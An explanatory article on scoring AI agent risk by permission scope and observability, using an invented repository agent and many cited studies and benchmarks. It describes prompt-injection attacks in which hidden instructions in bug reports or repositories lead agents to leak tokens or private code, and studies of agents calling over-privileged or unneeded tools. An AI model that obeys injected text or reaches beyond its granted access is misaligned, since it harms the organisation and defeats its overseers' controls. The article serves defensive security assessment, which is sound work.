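# Scoring AI agent risk by permission scope and observability

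## What permission scope and observability scores measure

Organisations give AI agents scores for permission scope and observability. A permission scope score rates how much an agent can access and change. An observability score rates how well the people responsible for the agent can tell, from available records, what it did and why. Security and risk teams use the scores, separately or together, to decide whether an agent may run, which systems it may access and how closely someone has to watch it.

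Here, an agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, finds no consensus on a definition and instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. Acting matters most for risk because an agent's mistake can take effect immediately, for example by deleting a file, while a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

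### The repository agent

The running example is an invented software company that stores its code in thirty repositories (project folders that keep every past version of each file) on a hosting service such as GitHub and uses an agent to maintain three of them. The agent reads bug reports, updates outdated libraries, repairs failing tests and proposes each change for an engineer to merge into the main version. Its configuration lists six tools: read a file, search the code, read a bug report, write to a branch (a separate line of changes), open a proposal to merge, and run a shell command.

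The agent needs a credential for most of this, a secret that a program presents to prove whose authority it acts on. Here the credential is an access token that an engineer created from a personal account. It lets the agent read and write in every repository that account can open, which is all thirty.

Shell commands run in a container, a type of sandbox that prevents programs inside it from altering the host machine. The programs can still connect to the internet, because nobody changed the default network setting, and they can read the token, because the version-control program in the container needs it to send changes to the hosting service.

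The software around the model also logs each tool call, recording the time, the tool's name, the arguments and whether the call succeeded. If a shell command starts other programs, those programs get no entries of their own. An engineer opens the log when something breaks. The agent's written instructions reserve merging for a human, but no setting on the hosting service enforces that.

### From the model's decision to an outside effect

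Suppose a customer reports that a test fails because a library is out of date. The host, the software that runs the agent, sends the model the report, its instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a structured call that specifies the writing tool, the repository, the file and its new contents. The call is only text, so nothing has changed yet. The host reads it, applies whatever checks the company has set up, attaches the token and sends a request to the hosting service. The service authenticates the request (establishes whose token it is) and then authorises it (decides whether that account may write to that repository). It stores the file and returns a confirmation, which the host logs and adds to the model's next input.

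Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the same sequence and use the moment of the call as their unit of analysis, because identity, intent, permission and policy must all come together at that point. They point out that the actor choosing the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime holding the credential and the service receiving the request may be four separate entities. That separation brings back an old security fault, the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who lacks it. If the customer in the example is an attacker who hides an instruction in the bug report, the hosting service still receives a valid token from a valid account, and the request doesn't show whether anyone at the company wanted the write.

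The effect can also extend beyond the stored file. Some companies automatically build and release software whenever the main version changes, so a single write can put new code on customers' machines. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes permissions from effects: "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence." In its model, the effects of a call include those on third parties, such as data that a service forwards elsewhere. A list of permissions is much easier to obtain than a list of effects, but anyone who bases a score on permissions has to use judgement to estimate the effects.

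### Declared, effective and exercised scope

An agent's declared scope is the set of actions and resources listed in its configuration, its documentation or a questionnaire. For the repository agent, that is six tools and three repositories. Its effective scope is every action and resource that its credentials, code and surroundings let it reach. This includes reading and writing in all thirty repositories, merging without an engineer, and exchanging data with outside internet addresses. Its exercised scope is the part of the effective scope that someone has observed it use. If the first month's log shows it reading from three repositories and writing to two, that access is its exercised scope so far.

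*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a more formal version of effective scope, called effective authority. It is the set of pairs of operation and resource that the agent can cause the deployment to perform at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. This includes actions that other software carries out on the agent's behalf. Effective authority can change even if nobody changes the agent's configuration. If the engineer in the example joins a new project and the account gains access to five repositories, the agent gains access to them too.

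Exercised scope is always within effective scope, but declared scope may not match either. A questionnaire can list a tool that the agent lacks permission to use, or omit access that the agent uses. Exercised scope is measured from the log, so a missing action makes the measured scope smaller without making the agent safer.

The gap between held and used permissions can be very wide. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to repositories) over-privileged. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, though agents work through the same kinds of account. Their own worked example resembles the repository agent. With an older type of GitHub token that carries the broad repository permission, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools,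 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two tools, both read-only. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) attributes the excess to many companies' habit of provisioning an agent as they would an employee's machine, with a fixed set of credentials for everything the role might ever need.

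Scope is also separate from autonomy, the freedom an agent has to decide how to pursue its goal. IMDA illustrates the difference with two software-engineering agents. One can search and read any file on its own judgement but cannot write or reach external systems, so it has a small range of actions but a good deal of autonomy. The other can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or by a fixed procedure. The second agent would be rated riskier on scope alone, but whether it is riskier depends on how carefully the human approves its actions.

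### Observability, monitoring and intervention

Observability is how well the people responsible for an agent can tell from available records what it did and why. It has at least two parts. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that are recorded, and fidelity is the recorded share of the details needed to reconstruct an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can count the call but can't tell what the agent learned from it.

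Monitoring begins when a person or system checks the record. This may happen while the agent runs, such as when an attempt at unauthorised access triggers an automatic alert, or weeks later in an audit. To intervene, someone must also be able to stop the action. According to IMDA, low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may call for halting the agent until a person has reviewed them.

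*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also treats these separately in its companion volume on agents, as auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility. Auditability requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. Runtime assurance requires that the agent in operation still behaves as it did when the organisation approved it, with monitoring that runs independently of the agent's own reports. Interruptibility requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so.

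An organisation can have any of these without the others. The repository agent has a fair log but almost no monitoring, since an engineer reads the log only after a failure. The engineer can intervene crudely by revoking the token, which would prevent further writes but would not bring back code that had already left the company.

Observability also depends on who can read an agent's logs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied applications built on AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. It noted that AutoGen's logs help developers find bugs, but that end users may see nothing meaningful unless someone turns the logs into explanations or dashboards.

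### The reasoning behind the scores and its two assumptions

The case for scoring scope is that narrow permissions limit harm whatever the model does. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm that could follow if an agent errs, misbehaves or falls under someone else's control. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however sophisticated its reasoning or evasion. This argument is strong because it does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented the attack.

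Narrowing an agent's permissions can leave it without some that it needs, and Noyan's experiment gives some idea of how often. Noyan used 600 task descriptions from an invented company, labelled each with the permissions it needed, and weighted permissions by risk. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total for an agent with every permission. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the figure to 84.4%, but the model withheld at least one required permission in about a fifth of the test tasks. The percentages include permissions removed by mistake, so they measure the reduction in exposure, not the harm avoided.

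Observability is scored for a different reason. Good records let people notice a mistake and correct it, which works best when the mistake is reversible. IMDA reports on Dayos, a company whose agent resolves routine IT requests such as password resets without an engineer, while a reviewer audits a sample of its actions every two weeks. The delay is tolerable because every action in that category can be reversed. Nian and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent reads customer records and emails something it should not have disclosed. A log cannot undo the disclosure, but a good one would let the company establish what leaked, whether the agent broke a policy and which component was responsible.

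The first argument assumes that the listed boundary holds. A boundary is anything that stops an action from taking effect, such as an access check, a container or a network rule. A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, which is why IMDA advises organisations to block a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent to avoid it. Real boundaries can also block less than their names suggest. Cihon and colleagues observe that a Docker container, which AutoGen uses by default to run code, keeps an agent from directly altering the host machine but by default still lets it reach the internet. A scorer who takes "runs in a container" to mean "cannot send data out" is assuming a network restriction that the default container doesn't have.

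Observability reduces risk only if the record is complete and someone uses it. Completeness is easy to confuse with integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the entries, but a cryptographically intact log can still lack a crucial entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires both, along with coverage and a link between each authorisation and the exact arguments of the call. Logs are also hard to use because agents take many actions at machine speed, and IMDA warns that organisations struggle to extract anything meaningful from the resulting volume.

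The two assumptions can also fail together. If a program in the repository agent's container sends the token to an outside address, it goes beyond what the company declared, and the log does not record the transfer. It would show only a shell command that ran the tests and succeeded.

### Ancestry

Scope scores draw on the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a program or user should hold only the privileges its job needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also linked scope to auditing, since fewer programs need to be audited if someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They presented least privilege as a design principle and gave no way to measure how far a system departs from it.

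Numerical scoring of security judgements came later, from work on software vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in use since 2005, converts a reviewer's answers to fixed questions about a flaw, such as how an attacker reaches it and what damage follows, into a score from 0 to 10. It scores defects in programs, but an agent can do harm even when its tools have no defects, by using them as intended on the wrong file.

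The third source for these scores is the levels of driving automation, which consider what a machine may do together with how people oversee it. Cihon and colleagues summarise the levels as depending on how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving tasks and what human oversight remains as a fallback. They applied the approach to agents by grading the source code of AutoGen applications on five attributes. The available actions and the operating environment represent impact, while the arrangement of agents' interactions, the human's place in the loop and observability represent oversight. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a car's designers specify the roads and conditions in which it may drive itself, whereas an agent's environment includes whatever its credentials and network allow it to reach.

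## How an agent's permission scope is turned into a score

An assessor can score an agent's scope from its source code, its list of tools, records of the calls it makes, or the changes those calls make in a test system. Code and tool lists are available before the agent runs, so they can inform the decision whether to run it, but they mostly show declared scope. Call records show exercised scope. A test system can show the consequences of particular actions, including some the deployed agent has not yet taken.

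### Inspecting the source code

Cihon and colleagues rate an agent from its orchestration code, the software that passes text to and from the model and connects it to tools. The rating is cheap and safe to produce because it doesn't require running the agent, and the method could extend to many applications. Their rubric has three levels for each of five attributes. A higher level means more autonomy, either because the agent can do more or because people can see or stop less of what it does.

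| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | None, conversation only | Preconfigured tools for specific actions | Code execution, which permits arbitrary actions |
| Environment | Constrained: limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Protected: a Docker container keeps the agent from directly modifying the machine it runs on | Unconstrained: access to the internet and the local machine |
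| Orchestration | Agents interact in a predetermined order | Interaction is flexible but finite | Interaction has no set end |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters apply the rubric by checking settings in the code. For actions, they check AutoGen's code-execution setting, and an application gets the higher level unless its developer explicitly turned code execution off. For environment, they check whether the code turns on Docker and whether it configures a web browser. Docker without a browser gets the lower level, Docker with a browser gets the middle level, and no Docker gets the higher level. The written rubric reserves the lower level for environments with limited internet access, but the browser check is a poor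 test of this because Docker allows internet access by default, with or without a browser.

Three researchers rated ten applications. Five were the most-starred projects that depend on AutoGen, and the researchers chose the other five because they considered them significant. Their consensus ratings follow.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
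|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Composio | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Sibyl System | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Dream Team | Higher | Middle | Middle | Higher | Lower |
| GraphRag_Ollama | Middle | Lower | Lower | Lower | Middle |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Letta | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
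| h2oGPT | Higher | Higher | Middle | Middle | Lower |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower | Middle |

Seven of the ten systems are at the higher level for both actions and environment, so those two ratings can't distinguish between them. Some, such as AutoGen Studio and Composio, are platforms on which users build their own agents with varying degrees of autonomy, so a platform's rating doesn't determine the rating of an agent built on it. Code inspection showed that Composio's code consistently overrode AutoGen's default and executed programs outside Docker.

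The paper's text and its table of scores differ on observability, where "lower" means better visibility. According to the text, no application received the lower level for actions or observability. The table matches this for actions, but for observability it lists five applications at the lower level, five at the middle and none at the higher. The table is more reliable, because the text attributes the result to open-source developers' interest in transparency and logs, which would explain why no application lacked logs but not why none had a dashboard. The text probably reverses the scale by mistake.

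The ratings for human involvement have a similar problem. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama as mixtures, in which one sub-agent consults a person and the others do not. Their coding rule assigns mixtures to the middle level, yet the table lists Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRag_Ollama at the lower.

#### Agreement between the raters

Cihon and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. They describe overall agreement, at 0.64, as substantial, but say it fell short of that for environment (0.60), observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human in the loop.

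Actions were hardest to rate because AutoGen's settings don't determine everything an application can do. Developers can write custom tools or add a second framework, and a rater then has to find that code and judge what it permits. Orchestration was easier to rate because it depends mainly on a setting that limits the number of rounds or replies. Environment posed a similar problem to actions because an agent inside a container may gain wider access by calling other systems. For observability, the raters struggled to separate logs that help a developer from information a user could act on.

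The low kappa for actions may also be partly due to how kappa corrects for chance. When eight of ten applications belong at one level, raters will often agree by luck, so the same rate of agreement produces a lower kappa. If the individual ratings had the same spread as the consensus, a kappa of 0.30 would mean any two raters agreed on actions about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 74% for observability and 80% for orchestration. The raters may therefore have disagreed about actions about as often as they did about the other attributes, but their ratings are still little help in telling these applications apart.

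#### The repository agent's code rating

The repository agent's code would be rated at the higher level for actions because it can run shell commands. Its environment is at the middle level under the written rubric because its container has an open network, but at the lower level under the coding rule because it has no browser. Its observability is at the middle level because it keeps logs. Its human-in-the-loop rating is at the middle level if the rater accepts the instruction that leaves merging to an engineer, and at the higher level if the rater counts only what the software enforces. Its orchestration rating would depend on whether the host limits the number of steps.

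None of these ratings accounts for the thirty repositories the token gives access to. If the engineer replaced it with a token for only three, the agent's effective scope would be much smaller, but all five ratings would stay the same. The hosting service stores the account's permissions, which don't appear in the agent's code.

Raters can also miss things that are in the code. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades 30 agent repositories for maturity and gives each repository a score range to account for capabilities that the graders could not assess. LangGraph, an agent framework, scores 29.9 if those capabilities count as zero and 40.3 if they are left out. The range for SWE-agent, a coding agent, is only 41.1 to 41.8 because the graders could assess almost all of its capabilities. A scope score could have a range too, but a cautious grader would assume that an unseen permission is present, whereas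 a cautious grader of maturity assumes that an unseen safeguard is absent.

Automated scanning finds more code but still requires judgement. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a scanner searched 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 operations that might matter for security, spread across 65 of them. The paper uses these as starting points for analysis and does not label them vulnerabilities. The count also depends on the scanner. Changing its filters altered the number of candidates it extracted from the same five repositories.

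### Counting tools by severity

A tool list is simpler than source code, and a scorer can weight each tool by the kind of change it can make. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do this for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their statistical models and rank them by the harm that a faulty one could cause. Their tool score is

T = min(0.5n₁ + 1.0n₂ + 2.5n₃ + 5.0n₄, 20)

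where n₁ is the number of tools that only read internal data, n₂ the number that only read from external services, n₃ the number that make reversible changes, such as writing a draft, and n₄ the number that make irreversible changes, such as executing a trade. The count covers every tool registered for the agent, whether or not the agent ever calls it. The total cannot exceed 20.

The tool score is one part of a wider risk score:

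R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10, and A is the agent's freedom from human oversight, from 1 to 5. The highest possible score, R, is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into Tier 1, which has the most demanding tests. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3. AIVSS, a scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents, also includes tools as one factor in a combined score.

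The limit of 20 prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the weighted tools to I × A would give it 32, close to the riskiest agents in their inventory. With the limit and the weights, it gets 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. Tools can contribute at most 8 points, so they alone cannot take an agent out of Tier 3.

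The paper's example inventory contradicts the abstract's broader claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Without the tool term, seven of the 17 agents would drop a tier, including two of the four in Tier 1. One of those two, a "capital reporter", gets 24 points from impact and autonomy, which would put it in Tier 2, but its tools add 5 more and move it to Tier 1. Twenty-three read-only internal tools would have been enough to move it there.

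The limit also gives the same T to agents with very different permissions. Four tools for making wire transfers bring T to 20, and so do forty tools for reading internal dashboards. Adding a fifth wire-transfer tool doesn't raise T. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the limit as a design parameter that an institution would need to calibrate against its own data. They tested the framework only on a simulated inventory with scores they assigned themselves, so the results don't show whether agents with a higher T do more damage.

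#### The repository agent's tool score

The repository agent has six registered tools.

| Tool | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Internal read | 0.5 |
| Search the code | Internal read | 0.5 |
| Read a bug report | Internal read | 0.5 |
| Write to a branch | Reversible write | 2.5 |
| Open a proposal to merge | Reversible write | 2.5 |
| Run a shell command | Reversible or irreversible write | 2.5 or 5.0 |
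| **Total** | | **9.0 or 11.5** |

The shell command doesn't fit any of the four classes, because its effect depends on which command the agent runs. It can list the files in a folder or send the token to a stranger. Scorers may call it reversible if they consider the container, but should call it irreversible if they consider the open network.

The rest of the score depends on impact and autonomy. An engineer opens the log only when something breaks, which resembles level 4 on the autonomy scale, where routine actions go unreviewed. If the scorer believes that an engineer merges every change, the agent only makes recommendations and its impact is about 5. With the lower tool score, R is then 15.6, just inside Tier 2. If the scorer notices that the agent can merge its own changes and that the company releases the main version automatically, an impact of 10 is defensible. R is then 27.6 or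 28.6, depending on the class of the shell command, and these two scores fall on opposite sides of the Tier 1 boundary. Recognising that the rule requiring an engineer to merge changes is not enforced adds 12 points, while the whole tool list adds between 3.6 and 4.6.

Tool counts can also fall while scope stays the same. Suppose the engineer removes the five narrow tools and keeps the shell. The agent can still read files, write to branches and open proposals from the command line with the same token, but its tool score drops from 11.5 to 5.

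Scoring an agent by the most consequential thing it can reach avoids that problem. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) has four tiers for software agents: reading and explaining, proposing a change without running it, editing and running tools in a sandbox, and affecting shared repositories, dependencies, credentials or deployment. The repository agent's token puts it in the fourth tier, with or without the narrow tools, although its container might suggest the third. But this scale would also put many useful coding agents together in the top tier.

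#### What the count includes and what it leaves out

Some evidence supports including the number of tools in the score. *OverAct* (2026) studied agents that make calls their users' requests do not justify. When agents had extra tools, excess calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of tools added, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Removing an unneeded tool therefore has a measurable benefit, at least in those tests.

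However, replacing the model behind an agent could change its exercised scope a great deal, even if the tool list and T stay the same. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between more and less privileged tools when the less privileged ones were sufficient. Six models violated least privilege in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models with downloadable weights. Models were also more likely to choose a more privileged tool after a less privileged one had failed.

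Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which least privilege can apply: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step calls for a given tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits. A tool count covers only the first of these. For the repository agent, the arguments matter more, because the writing tool accepts any repository name and the token works for all thirty. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could call, but none of which checked argument values by default.

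Assigning a severity class requires information about each tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a tool's provider label it read-only or destructive. These labels are the obvious source of that information, but they are not always reliable. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the specification treats them as advisory, so a scorer who copies them into the formula is relying on the provider's description.

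Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified a much larger set of tools, 177,436 from public MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. A language model sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. It also judged whether each server gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's service, or an unconstrained one, such as a web browser. The second distinction would help classify the repository agent's shell, which is both an action tool and general-purpose.

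To check the model's labels, Stein had fourteen people label 100 tools each. Their labels for perception, reasoning or action matched the model's 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. Six experts also labelled environments as constrained or unconstrained, and their labels matched the model's 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3. Actions had been the harder attribute for Cihon and colleagues' raters, but they judged everything an application could do, whereas Stein's raters judged one described tool at a time.

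Weighting tools by downloads also changes the mix. Action tools made up 36% of the tools Stein found but 65% of downloads in February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024. Tools for unconstrained environments were 14% of the total but 45% of downloads. Downloads measure use imperfectly because they record installations, not calls, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. They still suggest that counting available tools understates how much developers favour powerful ones.

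### Rating the calls an agent makes

Call records show what an agent did with its permissions. The largest study of such records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its Claude models. Claude then rated each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, given the surrounding context, including the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Risk ranged from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where the action could cause substantial harm. Autonomy was rated low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then averaged the ratings within clusters of similar calls.

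Most of the activity was low-risk. Among the example clusters Anthropic lists, the riskiest contained calls that built hidden ways to steal API keys, and it averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. The cluster most similar to the repository agent contained calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications, and it averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

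Anthropic also estimated that about 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in this sample.

These figures have several limits, most of which Anthropic states itself:

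- Claude produced the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement that wasn't there, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds.
- The ratings have no fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic regards them as useful for comparing actions with one another and not as precise measurements.
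- Claude could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it doesn't know whether the financial trades in the sample took place.
- The sample consists of single calls, so an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for more than one that finishes its work in three. It also can't show harm that builds up over a sequence of harmless-looking steps.
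- Clusters from only a few customers do not appear in the results, which could hide unusual and risky uses.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as its coding agent Claude Code. Those sessions show that people change how much freedom they give an agent as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turning on automatic approval removes a boundary without changing the tool list, so a score calculated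 before the change can quickly go out of date.

Turn length is a weak measure of permission scope, since an agent can spend an hour reading files or delete a database in a second. Anthropic calls it an imperfect measure even of autonomy. Turns may get shorter because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, or longer because a more ambitious user assigns longer tasks.

#### What call records would show about the repository agent

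To rate the repository agent in the same way, the company would need its call log and the kind of context Claude had in Anthropic's study. The context matters because the same write can be routine or alarming depending on what the bug report asked for. The company would also need enough records of ordinary work to include rare tasks. Shell commands would still be hard to rate, because the log doesn't show which programs they start.

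Even a long, complete log would show only the scope the agent has exercised. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states, "A successful permitted action does not show what else the identity can do." It recommends testing a boundary both ways, by attempting something the agent should not be able to do and confirming that the actions it needs still work. The engineer could use the agent's token to try a harmless write in a fourth repository. The write would succeed, revealing access that a month of clean logs would not have shown.

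The permissions an agent is observed using are also an unreliable guide to the ones it needs. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding agent needs a permission by running a task with all the requested permissions, then again without that one. If the agent still finishes the task, it probably didn't need the permission. Overlapping permissions complicate the test, because an agent may finish when either of two permissions is removed but fail when both are.

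### Comparing a system before and after an attack

A call record shows that an agent attempted a call, but two calls to the same tool can do very different amounts of damage. DamageFlow, a 2026 benchmark, tries to measure the damage directly. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, the paper that introduces it, argues that the usual measure of an agent's security, the share of attacks that succeed, counts a misleading draft email and a deleted repository as equal failures.

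DamageFlow tests agents against attacks in sandboxed copies of email, document, code repository and tool registry systems. The attacks include instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, malicious or misleading tool descriptions, and harmful instructions passed from one agent to another. After each run, an automatic check compares the system with its earlier state and scores the changes that took effect. What the agent wrote about its intentions doesn't affect the score.

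The benchmark's Blast Radius Score uses four components to rate an agent's unauthorised effects. Resource sensitivity depends on what the agent affected, so customer records would count for more than a test file. Action impact depends on what the agent did, since deleting a record is generally worse than reading it. Propagation is how far the effect spread, for example to other agents. Recovery cost is how hard it would be to repair the damage.

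In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack success rate, 20%, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. Equal success rates can therefore hide large differences in damage. The exact factor is less informative, because it depends on how the score weights a leaked password against a deleted file. The paper also tested BlastGuard, a control system that determines which permissions the user's request justifies, tracks untrusted material and checks actions before they change anything. It reduced unauthorised damage while preserving 87.5% of the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks.

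Comparing a system's state before and after an agent acts works well for detecting changes but badly for detecting disclosures, because an agent can read a secret and send it away without altering any files. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in business software, therefore uses three kinds of check. The first compares the application's state with a baseline from before the attempt, the second looks for protected information in the application's responses, and the third uses a monitored listener to catch effects outside the application. The researchers also confirm that each check stays negative before any attack, so that ordinary activity doesn't trigger it.

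The comparison must also cover files outside the project folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. Writes accounted for 44%, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of reports, some of the harm was to system files, users' personal files or stored secrets outside the project the agent was working on, where a test that compared only the project folder would have missed it.

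*Lingering Authority* (2026) measured unsafe effects in coding agents under different kinds of restriction, and its results show why narrow declared permissions may not be enough. With full access, every run broke the rules of its task, and the average blast radius was 6.65 on the paper's own scale. Violations still occurred in 82% of runs with a fixed list of permitted actions and in 86% with a coarse sandbox. The remaining problem was often timing, because an agent might have good reason to read a file at one stage of a task but not at another. PORTICO, the paper's own system, grants and withdraws access to specific resources as the task proceeds, and it had no violations in 85 runs. That result is probably due in part to the test, in which runs are scored on the same distinctions that PORTICO enforces.

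Blast radius figures from different sources are not comparable, even under the same name. Prediction Guard, a company that sells AI security software, also publishes a "Blast Radius Score". Its formula takes ratings from 1 to 5 for an agent's data access, tool permissions and network reach, multiplies each by a weight the customer chooses, and adds the results. A security team can calculate this score from the agent's declared scope before deployment, whereas DamageFlow's score is based on what agents did under attack. Prediction Guard describes its formula as illustrative and not based on any published standard.

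#### What a damage test of the repository agent would need

To measure the repository agent's blast radius, the company would have to build a disposable copy of its environment. The copy would need all thirty repositories, since a test with only the three declared ones would leave out most of what the agent can reach. It would also need the container, a token with the same permissions as the real one, and a stand-in for the automatic release system. The testers could add fake secrets and a network listener to detect leaks.

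The testers would record the starting state, plant a hidden instruction in a bug report and let the agent work. Suppose the agent edits the release script in a fourth repository. Comparing the final state with the starting state would show only one changed file, but resource sensitivity would be high because that script controls releases. Propagation would depend on whether the stand-in system built and shipped the altered software. Recovery might take one command if the testers stopped the release, or weeks if customers had installed the altered software.

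In another run, the agent might send its token to the listener and leave every repository untouched. The state comparison would show no damage, so the testers would have to score the leak from the listener's record. They would also have to decide how heavily to score a stolen token that nobody has used yet, which requires estimating everything the token gives access to.

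## Why an agent's real permissions exceed those listed

An agent can often access more than its configuration specifies, even when every access check works as designed. A check tests whether an account may perform an operation on a resource. The result does not depend on the agent's task or on which tools and repositories are listed in its configuration. The repository agent can therefore write to repositories outside the three listed for it.

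### Broad tokens and inherited rights

The credential usually accounts for much of the gap between an agent's listed and real permissions. In the GitHub case from Parkinson and colleagues, a broad token gives a coding assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. In their worked example, the user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. Forty tools across 50 repositories make roughly 2,000 combinations, while summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two. The 2,000 figure is only an order of magnitude, because not every tool acts on a single repository.

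A fine-grained token, which the user can limit to reading one repository, would fit that task. But the next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A user who doesn't want to issue a new token for every task grants enough access for all of them, which is more than any single task needs. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this also happens when an agent has its own account, as industry guidance recommends, because a general-purpose agent still has to handle many kinds of task.

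When an agent uses a shared account, everyone who can talk to it may inherit its permissions, whereas a personal token gives the agent one person's rights. Surapani and colleagues note that the organisation running an agent may expose tools that a particular user isn't authorised to use. Suppose a company gives a shared assistant access to payroll because the finance team needs it. A warehouse employee could then ask the assistant for a colleague's salary, and the payroll system would receive the request from an account that has permission.

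The repository agent uses a personal token, and its declared and effective scope differ as follows.

| | Declared scope | Effective scope |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 3 | 30 |
| Combinations of a narrow tool and a repository | 15 | 150 |
| Merging into the main version | Engineers only | The agent too, wherever the engineer's account may merge |
| Operations with no tool of their own | None | Anything the account may do, through the shell |

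### Tools that accept any instruction

The table's last row comes from the shell, a tool whose argument is a program. The agent can reach whatever the operating system lets that program touch, along with every service that will accept a credential the program can read. The repository agent has no tool for merging, yet one shell command can send a merge request to the hosting service with the engineer's token attached. The container can work perfectly and still pass this request on, because the request is an ordinary outgoing connection. (Containers that fail to hold are a separate problem.)

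Other tools have the same property to a lesser degree. A database tool that accepts any query can delete records as well as look them up if its account permits deletion. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which MCP servers, the programs that supply tools, frequently ran with broad access to the host machine.

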